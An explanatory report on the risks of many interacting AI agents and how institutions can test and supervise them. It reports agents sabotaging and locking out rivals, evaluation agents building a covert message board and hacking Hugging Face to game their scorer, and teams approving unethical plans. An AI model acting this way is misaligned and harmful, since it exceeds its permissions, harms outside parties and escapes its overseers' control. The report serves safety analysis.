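# Are institutions and AI developers ready for a world of many interacting AI agents?

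## What changes when AI agents deal with one another

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans how to make progress on a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. This repetition distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once. The language model itself only produces text. Surrounding software turns that text into actions, such as sending an email or filling in a form, and feeds the outcome back to the model. In the simplest arrangement, one agent works for one person, but agents increasingly interact with agents that belong to somebody else.

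Suppose a customer asks the assistant on her phone to return a pair of boots and get her money back, and the assistant writes to the shop's returns agent. The customer is her assistant's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The shop is the returns agent's principal and also its deploying organisation, the one that put it to work. The shop probably uses a model trained by a developer, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that trains the models on which agents run. Both agents may well run on the same developer's model. The returns agent delegates when it passes part of the job to a warehouse agent, along with permission to book a courier.

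These three agents form a multi-agent system, which is two or more agents that can each affect what another does or knows. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared for the Australian government, points out that agents can be linked without having a conversation. One agent can edit a file that another later reads. The shop can also have such a system without knowing it. It may have built the returns agent to talk to people, but a customer who sends an assistant in her place adds an agent that the shop neither chose nor controls.

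Researchers say that agents "negotiate", "compete" or "collude". The words describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, and do not imply human-like intent.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Most safety work examines one system at a time, which can miss failures that arise when systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on such a failure. The researchers trained one model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Either model would have passed a test alone under its own country's rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers used versions of GPT-3.5 and chose conventions that clash, so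 these results don't show how often such failures would happen on real roads.

Errors can also change in kind as they pass from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks an office chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain prose, leaving out the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket departing from the wrong city. A form with compulsory fields would have stopped the purchase, because the booking agent would have found two fields empty and told the chatbot to ask for the missing details.

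A real case occurred in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When a Claude model was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list had existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Mixing models from different developers is a common remedy for shared blind spots, but Reid and colleagues observe that this group was already mixed.

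Having several agents check one another gives less protection than it seems to when their models are alike. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A vote among three agents on whether to approve a refund may therefore be little more reliable than one agent's decision.

Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge. Even if the customer's assistant serves the customer perfectly and the returns agent serves the shop perfectly, the customer and the shop still want different things.

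Organisations have always had to get acceptable results out of fallible people, and many of their methods also work for AI agents. They limit what each employee may do, separate the person who requests a payment from the person who approves it, keep records and vet suppliers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, states that none of the failures in the study is entirely new. Reid and colleagues themselves call some of them genuinely new, because the assumptions behind the old remedies no longer hold. Those remedies fail where they depend on people being slow, varied or afraid of losing their jobs. A supervisor can step in when staff work at human speed, but an error among agents can spread before anyone reads the first alert. Employees make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one agent can make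 the same mistake at once, which is called a correlated failure. The threat of dismissal restrains a clerk but does not restrain a temporary software process.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures by whether the agents' goals match and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act well together. For example, the returns agent might tell the customer to post the boots while the warehouse agent sends a courier to collect them. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as models get better at communicating, though they may persist where agents decide in a split second or privacy limits what they can share.

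They use "conflict" to mean much more than fighting. It covers any case in which agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for any other. (Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier.) Examples include an overfished lake and a lawsuit that both sides would have done better to settle. Another of their examples involves no ill will. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later and cancel the rest. That user gains, but if every diner's assistant does the same, restaurants hold tables for people who never come and nobody can book.

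Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that the agents' principals did not authorize. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other data. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. The software was simpler than today's agents. Nobody found an agreement, so the evidence for collusion comes from the margins. The case matters because a pricing program can learn that matching a rival's price is more profitable than undercutting it, without instructions from its owner or any exchange of messages.

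General progress in AI should reduce miscoordination, but it may make conflict and collusion worse, because more capable agents are better at acting on harmful incentives. Waiting for better models is therefore a reasonable way to handle the double-booked courier but not the restaurant tables.

Some failures have little to do with goals and come from weaknesses in the agents or in their connections. Hammond and colleagues therefore add seven risk factors, conditions through which failures can arise:

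- Information asymmetries: one agent has information that another needs, such as the true condition of the boots, and its principal may gain if it stays hidden.
- Network effects: a small change in a few agents, or in which agents connect to which, can change the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training methods and users' choices can favour undesirable traits, for instance if people keep the assistants that bargain most ruthlessly.
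- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adjusting to one another can enter feedback loops. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss deals that would benefit both sides.
- Emergent agency: harmless agents can, in combination, acquire abilities or goals that none of them has alone.
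- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open new routes of attack, including attacks that pass from one agent to the next.

The factors overlap. For example, hidden information might start a dispute between two agents, a feedback loop might escalate it, and a lack of trust might keep it going.

### Who is in a position to act

A shop that learns it faces a "network effect" still does not know whom to contact. Reid and colleagues organise the same subject around control, using three tiers defined by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

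Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent in the system, as the shop does with its returns and warehouse agents. The shop can read both agents' logs, rewrite their instructions and shut them down, so its main concern is whether they work well together.

In federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared setting under agreed rules. An online marketplace might require the shop and its suppliers to use common message formats, meet testing requirements and follow a procedure for disputes. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because of a shared international framework. Each organisation still governs its own agents but cannot inspect or stop the others'.

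In an open environment, such as the public internet, agents interact without a common authority over them. An organisation can give its agent narrow goals and few tools, and treat every counterparty as a possible attacker. Or it can deploy a more capable agent that deals only with others that verifiably follow the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on agent infrastructure, which means shared systems outside the agents, such as identity registers and reputation records. Reid and colleagues judge this infrastructure largely immature.

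They also write that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there, but their own warning about customers' agents suggests that it can also end up there without choosing to. A shop that keeps its returns agent off the open web can still receive messages from a stranger's assistant through its contact form. Its real tier depends on who is sending the messages, which the shop may be unable to tell.

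Four management practices come under strain once agents interact.

Attribution means establishing which agents and principals caused an outcome. If the refund for the boots goes to the wrong account, the explanation may be partly in the shop's logs and partly in the records of the company behind the customer's assistant, and neither company can see both. Sometimes there is no decisive error, because the harm came from a series of steps that were each reasonable.

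Authorisation means ensuring that every agent acts with a mandate from a principal. This is harder when agents delegate to one another. An agent that lacks a permission can ask one that has it, and the second agent may comply because it mistakes the request for a legitimate instruction. Security engineers call this a confused deputy failure. Language models are especially prone to it because their training does not generally teach them to question the authority of whoever instructs them. The usual defence is to pass on less authority at each step and to check the mandate again before any consequential action.

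People responsible for overseeing agents must be able to see what the agents are doing, understand it and intervene. More agents produce more actions to review, and reviewers who face constant approval requests start to approve them by reflex. The reasons for a decision may also be spread across several agents' logs, so that a reviewer can follow each log and still not understand why the decision was made.

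Evaluation means establishing that a system is fit for its purpose, before and during use. Evaluators of interacting agents need to test the whole group together, over many rounds and in repeated runs, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. This is expensive within one company, and it requires cooperation when the agents belong to several companies, because no participant can faithfully reproduce agents whose design it cannot see.

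### How common these dealings are

Planned coordination between agents inside companies was rare in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted selected online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found organisations that had several agents but had not deliberately connected them across business functions. Coding tools were the main exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Customer-facing systems sometimes route a query from one agent to another, but often only one agent is active at a time. These findings are a snapshot of selected firms in a fast-moving market, not a survey.

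Web traffic data are weaker evidence against that picture than one headline suggests. In June, *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that bots had overtaken humans in web traffic as measured by Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains that this measure covers requests for web pages by bots of every kind, and that AI bots averaged only 4.2% of such requests in 2025. Across all web requests, including those for images and other files, the bot share was 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

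Many AI bots are not acting for anyone in a transaction. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare report that in June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose the company can identify were made to gather training data.

The closest measurement of agents proper comes from the security firm HUMAN. Fortune (2026) reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold, but from a very small base. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that agents remained a tiny percentage of the more than one quadrillion online interactions in HUMAN's 2025 data. Growth has also not been steady everywhere. Akamai, a large network operator, recorded a fall in agent traffic in December 2025 while other AI bot traffic rose.

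Shopping gives a clearer test because an order is a completed act. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% in a year. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but agents placed only about one Black Friday order in 6,150. Even those orders did not necessarily go to other agents. In business purchasing, too, the other side is often still a person. For example, the company Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with suppliers' human negotiators.

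Agents meet in large numbers on Moltbook, a social network made for them. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, reports more than 770,000 registered agents, of which about 90,700 (12%) were active in the period researchers studied. Ruan also reports more than two million monthly users of OpenClaw, the open-source software on which many personal agents run. Registration and user counts only roughly indicate how many agents are at work.

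None of these sources directly counts dealings between agents. Together they suggest that agents with different owners still rarely bargain or trade with one another, but that their capacity to do so is growing quickly from a low base. Indirect contact is probably much more common and harder to see. Agents working for different colleagues already encounter one another through shared documents, calendars and code. They also use tools that other agents wrote. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools published through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

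### What readiness means

Preparing for this involves many separate jobs, such as supervising agents, identifying them and deciding who pays for the harm they cause. Readiness for each job has four parts: someone is accountable for it and able to act, a method exists, the method is in use, and evidence shows that the method works when agents interact.

Some of these parts can be present while others are missing. Suppose the shop makes a manager answerable for refunds, but an outside supplier runs the returns agent and only the supplier can switch it off. The manager then has no power to stop the agent. Or if the shop's policy caps daily refunds but nobody has built the cap into the software, the shop has a method for limiting refunds but isn't using it.

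Evidence is the easiest part to misread, because a returns agent's good record with people doesn't show how it will respond to customers' AI assistants. The shop may have run the agent for a year with few bad refunds because customers asked once and accepted a refusal. An assistant can rephrase the same request a thousand times overnight at almost no cost to the customer, and ten thousand customers may have the same assistant.

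## Testing how AI agents behave in groups

To find out how the shop's returns agent copes with customers' assistants, a tester has to run them together. The tester builds a small artificial world, places several agents in it, and records what they do to one another and to everyone else. Building that world takes most of the skill, because its design limits which failures can appear.

The test environment should give agents the tools and permissions they will have in real use. If they can only exchange messages, the tester won't see one overwrite another's files. The environment should also include a resource they can waste or compete for, such as a refund budget. The right mix of models depends on which other agents they will encounter in use. Copies of one model can reasonably represent a company's own team of agents, but a returns agent that deals with the public should be tested with assistants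 from several developers, including some instructed to cheat. The tester also decides whether each agent's instructions mention the others and whether the agents can message one another. The length of the test matters too, because a prolonged conflict or a feedback loop may take many rounds to develop.

The tester then needs something to compare the group with. Ten agents may beat one simply because they use ten times as much computation, so a fair test compares them with a single agent that can use the same total amount. To find out whether communication helps, the tester can compare the group with agents that work separately but use the same total amount of computation.

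How much better a group of agents performs than agents working separately can depend on how the two are compared. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told 45 agents to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and gave them a forum on which to coordinate. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that searched separately, each in an assigned place, found 21. The group used 27 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure a model's work, and the separate agents used 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code to which the researchers had confined the separate agents.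 Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, suspects that this near-tie understates how much coordination helps in a real attack, where agents working in parallel can make more moves before the defenders respond (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

A tester must also decide whose harm to count. If two shops' pricing agents settle on a high price, both shops gain, and a test that scores only their profits would count this as a success. The results show the harm of overcharging customers only if the tester also measures what customers pay.

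The number of runs a test needs depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies 15 kinds of group failure, but many of its tests use three to ten runs per condition. A group that fails 45% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of completing five runs without failing. If there were no failures in 120 runs, the tester could rule out failure rates above about 2.5% with 95% confidence.

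### Agents with clashing instructions

Anthropic ran an experiment on conflict between agents, based on behaviour it had seen in real use, and repeated it 120 times per model. Three copies of one model had four hours to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different new programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others were there.

Each instruction was ordinary by itself, but the combination led the agents into conflict. With every model, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own software. In some runs one agent won by force, and in others all but one gave up. Some groups agreed on a truce, and in many of these cases the agents apologized, cleaned up and asked for a person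 to step in.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Among Anthropic's Claude models, Mythos is more capable than Opus, Opus is more capable than Sonnet, and higher version numbers are newer.

Better models may not be solving the problem. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and on a live system the lockout could do damage before the truce. A truce may also be a poor result for the agents' users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents dropped the jobs their users had given them. A tester who counts truces would score that run as a success, even though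 two of the three agents failed to follow their users' instructions.

### Agents with a common project

Agents that share a goal have different problems. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a forum, a shared code repository and twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The games were bad with all five models tested. Results were similar whether the researchers prescribed roles, appointed one agent as chief executive or let the agents organise themselves.

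The models differed in how they divided the work. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the game's code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged, often because the changes conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but each agent kept largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still merged most of what they proposed. A high merge rate alone therefore doesn't show that agents worked together.

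In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Like the assistants that reserve every table in town, the agents overused a shared resource.

Scarcity can also produce alliances. Huang and colleagues had three agents compete for 20 cheap hours of computing when their jobs needed 30 in total. An agent that finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, the agent that went first moved the third agent up, and it never moved up the second. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to take the cheap hours between them, and the second could not finish. When the researchers charged $80 for each move, the alliance was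 brief and fewer runs ended that way. Across their experiments, telling agents to behave fairly was often not enough, and changing the rules in this way looks more promising.

Giving agents a forum does not ensure that they pool what they know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option, while the facts split among them pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups built on the other models did so in 17% to 36%.

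Those agents gave too little weight to a lone colleague, but agents can also believe a colleague too readily. In another test, an agent chose routes using reports from four informants, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not told that an informant might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Developers cannot fix both weaknesses by making agents more sceptical in general, because more sceptical agents would also discount the colleague who has the decisive fact.

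### Why a team can behave worse than one agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. The researchers built a consultancy and a software team, each from copies of one model, and gave the teams and the single model the same 12 tasks. Ten were consultancy projects based on cases in which American federal agencies had acted against companies. One project was to raise the profits of a regional bank, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending.

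The two software tasks also set money or popularity against people's interests. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories drew more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers asked the single consultant to simulate a discussion among the same roles and allowed the single programmer more rounds of work.

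With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, "ethics" meant following the principles Anthropic publishes for its models. For the software, it meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer cases of sepsis. Refusals explain only about a fifth of the consultancy's ethics gap. Single agents refused projects more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but excluding refusals only narrows the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams also scored the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

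Transcripts suggest that teams overlook ethical problems partly because of how they divide work. A manager agent splits the job, and each of the other agents sees only its own piece. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did it without considering whether the plan was ethical, while single agents, which saw the whole problem, always considered this. When some agents in a team raised concerns by email, the others ignored them and then left them out of later messages. In one software run, an agent approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced method itself. Reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, so their reviews did little to check it.

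The gap shrank with the next Opus model, but only on some tasks. The figures below are Shen and colleagues' estimates of the team's ethics score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them remained. Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no such gap, but its single agents already scored poorly. Teams of GPT-5-mini agents were much less effective than single agents because they struggled with basics such as formatting an email. All of these models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. But they do show that a developer cannot predict how a team will behave from how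 a single agent behaves, even when the next model is better behaved.

### Checkers that fail together

Anthropic's experiments produced small examples of the sameness behind correlated failures. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents were asked to write short fiction on any subject, and several submitted a story called "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

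Coincidences like these do no harm in a story, but they let more errors through when several agents check the same work. Suppose the shop has three agents examine every refund, and each misses 5% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error 0.0125% of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), so on average 10 out of 80,000 bad refunds get through. If they always miss the same errors, 5% get through, or 4,000.

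Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes, and a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that a tenth of each agent's misses come from a blind spot that all three share and that the rest are independent. The three agents together then miss about 0.51% of errors, 41 times the rate if all their misses were independent. The shared blind spot accounts for 0.5%, so adding more checkers with the same blind spot cannot bring the total below that. A tester can estimate the overlap by planting known errors, counting how many get past all the checkers and comparing that count with the number expected if the checkers' misses were independent.

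To reduce the overlap, Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a model from a different family, which is still unusual. But instructions can also make agents less independent. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five agents that produced a treatment plan for a patient. The second agent applied the clinical guidelines and reached the right plan. The third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The last two were an auditor and a summariser. With no mention of the doctor's standing, the chain chose the right plan in all ten runs. When the researchers told the auditor and summariser that the doctor was highly experienced, the chain chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though the same instructions warned that authorities can be wrong.

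In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, ten agents assessed a false news story. Seven relied on popular sources and three checked specialist ones. A summarising agent then called the story true in six of ten runs. The researchers suggest that it followed the majority, but in four of those six runs, more agents had labelled the story fake than true. The prestige and popularity of the sources may have influenced the verdict more than the number of agents on each side.

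### Accepting correction alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when every member is. The result is mathematical and doesn't depend on any particular AI model.

The argument builds on an older game with one agent and one person. The agent can take an action, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide. The action is worth some amount u, which may be negative and which the agent can only estimate. Switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Real people make mistakes, so a confident enough agent does better by its own estimate if it doesn't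 wait. When the agent's estimate of u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β measures how error-prone the person is. In words, the agent defers when it is unsure of itself or regards the person as reliable.

Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, and the joint result is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂.

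An agent that waits now risks the manager running only the other agent's campaign. If agent 2 waits, agent 1's expected payoff is 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching, so it launches. Agent 2's expected payoff is then 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Neither can do better by changing its choice alone. Agent 1's expected payoff is -0.10 and agent 2's is 0.10, although each would have been about 0.4 if both had waited.

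The shared budget causes the problem, because an agent's choice depends on how much difference its own action makes, given what the other does. If the two campaigns' results added up, agent 1's launch would always make a difference of u₁, as it does when agent 1 is alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this additive case, agents that wait alone also wait together, however many there are. With the shared budget, and agent 2 already launching, agent 1's launch makes a difference of 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, so its low opinion of the other campaign becomes a reason to launch its own. The expected difference is 0.384, which is above the limit for waiting, now down to 0.16.

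In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two countries' cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. If both agents wait for their governments, each gets 6. If both act immediately, each gets 3, and an agent that waits while the other acts gets only 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, so the result depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

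The model leaves out communication, which might help the agents agree to wait or might give them new ways to mislead each other. It also assumes that an agent can launch a campaign over the manager's objection. A deploying organisation can often prevent this, for example by requiring an approval that only the manager's account can give. The agents then cannot race each other.

### What developers test before release

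Developers publish the results of their pre-release tests in documents called system cards. In late August 2026, Anderson counted only two kinds of group test in them: some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Anderson found no card from OpenAI or Google that went further.

The count is slightly too low because Anthropic's cards also give scores for teams on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 83.73% for one agent and 86.57% for several. R&D World (2026), drawing on a later card, lists 88.0% and 93.3% for Mythos 5. These scores measure whether a team finds more than a single agent does, which matters commercially, but not whether the team behaves worse.

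Methods for testing how agents behave in groups therefore exist, but as of August developers did not regularly use them when releasing a model. Anthropic published its experiments on conflict and conformity separately, as research. Anderson's count predates the autumn releases, including the models described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so coverage may have improved since.

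### How well laboratory groups predict real ones

There are good reasons to doubt that these experiments predict how deployed agents will behave. Anthropic's groups consisted of Claude models with nearly identical instructions and histories, and the company expects deployed agents to vary more. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. Huang and colleagues wrote the incentives, and sometimes the personalities, that their agents acted on. A 98% truce rate in one artificial dispute can't be used to estimate how often real disputes between agents will end well.

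Laboratory tests of agent groups can also understate risks. Anderson cites work by Papadopoulos and colleagues on how bad ideas spread from agent to agent, which found that the risk is easy to reduce for now. Anderson adds that they may have found this partly because ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate.

The experiments are better evidence for a narrower claim. Shen and colleagues claim only that in some realistic situations, a model follows its developer's principles when working alone but departs from them in a team. A few solid cases are enough to establish this and to refute the assumption that safe agents make a safe group.

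Events outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board while attacking the company Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. In Anderson's reading, the agents in both cases were meant to work independently. Testers who think they are examining one agent may therefore already be examining a group.

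How informative a test is depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can closely match real use by testing the same models with the same instructions and tools. Members of an online marketplace could bring their agents to a shared trial. On the open web, a test can expose a weakness in the returns agent, but passing is much less reassuring because the assistants that will cause problems next year may not exist yet.

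## Supervising large numbers of agents inside an AI company

An AI company has sole control of its own agents, so it should find them easier to supervise than anyone else's. But it also has many to keep track of. Developers start thousands at a time, in batches called runs, to train a new model, test it or have it do research.

Each run needs one owner who knows what the agents are for and what they are allowed to access, and who has the authority to end the run. Warnings must reach that owner, whether they come from monitoring software or from a colleague who has seen something odd. The company also needs a stopping rule written in advance, because stopping a run wastes expensive computing time, and an engineer who gets an ambiguous alert at night is under pressure to let it continue. Agents may also get into other people's systems, so someone must be responsible for finding out who was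 affected and telling those people.

OpenAI's arrangements failed at several of these points in the summer of 2026. About 700 of its agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not realise this for nine days.

### How OpenAI missed the warnings

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately, but others found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

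On 27 June, monitoring software raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and took it down. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. The leaders handling the incident still did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

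By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new board. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research investigated what happened on it (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the board by 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute. About 700 of them joined the intrusion into Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

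The agents had 898 hacking exercises to solve. These included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board came from that group. METR and Redwood conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

The agents formed a chain of command that no person had set up. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents refused to take part, and others had doubts but continued. One of the doubters paused because it considered the attack unauthorised, then took another agent's message as authorisation and went ahead. The message said "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

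Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By the time OpenAI understood its own role, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which the agents had also been attacking. Investigators connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced the connection publicly on 21 July.

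Nearly all of the delay in warning Hugging Face occurred because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found out, so a better procedure for contacting outsiders would have helped little by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, suggests that OpenAI might never have noticed if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face.

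OpenAI may have ended much of the attack by accident. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July. METR and Redwood could not establish why, but they thought it likely that OpenAI had shut down those agents' evaluations without realising what the agents were doing (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). When OpenAI deliberately shut down the main model, it stopped almost all copies on 23 July but found one more, a little-used version, on 29 July. This suggests that the company had no complete list of where the model was running.

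The alert of 27 June is the most useful part of this history because software detected the activity and people correctly identified its source. But they did not treat unauthorised communication between agents as a reason to stop, and the leaders who later decided to resume testing did not know about it. More monitoring would have sent more alerts to people who had already judged such behaviour acceptable.

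Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic paused its riskiest evaluations and some of its training.

### What OpenAI changed

Before July, OpenAI had stronger safeguards for its customers' agents than for the ones it was testing. It deliberately ran these evaluations without some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same exercises.

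OpenAI also had software that checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misconduct. It covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not these evaluations. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Under the new stopping rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The whole process should take about an hour, which would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from a first foothold at Hugging Face to wide control of its systems.

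The rule also reverses the default. In June the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it, whereas now a run with a severe alert should stop unless somebody can show that the alert is false. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on which alerts count as severe. OpenAI's technical report describes planned escalation triggers, which include unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Under such a trigger, the message board that staff saw in May and June would have been reported to more senior people. OpenAI also says it will specify which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, arrange for affected outsiders to be told and approve a restart.

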